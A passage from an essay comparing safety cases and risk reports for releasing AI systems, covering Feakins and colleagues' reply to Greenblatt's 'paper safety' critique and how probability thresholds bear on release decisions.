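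Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", meaning documents that only confirm a decision someone has already made. A proper safety case collects evidence about hazards from the start of development, while there is still time to change the design. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not remove the incentive, because the company that writes the safety case still wants to release the product.

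Another proposal is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, a reviewer of a graded safety case would need much of what a risk case contains, because she cannot calculate a likelihood ratio without estimating how likely the evidence would be if the system were unsafe.

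A safety case and a risk report differ less than the debate suggests if both state probabilities. A safety case that gives 97 per cent confidence in a claim also gives a 3 per cent chance that the claim is false. The main difference is that a developer whose safety case falls short of the threshold is not supposed to release the system, whereas a risk report can put the chance of a catastrophe at 3 per cent without preventing release. A regulator who preferred risk reports would therefore still have to decide how much risk is too much.
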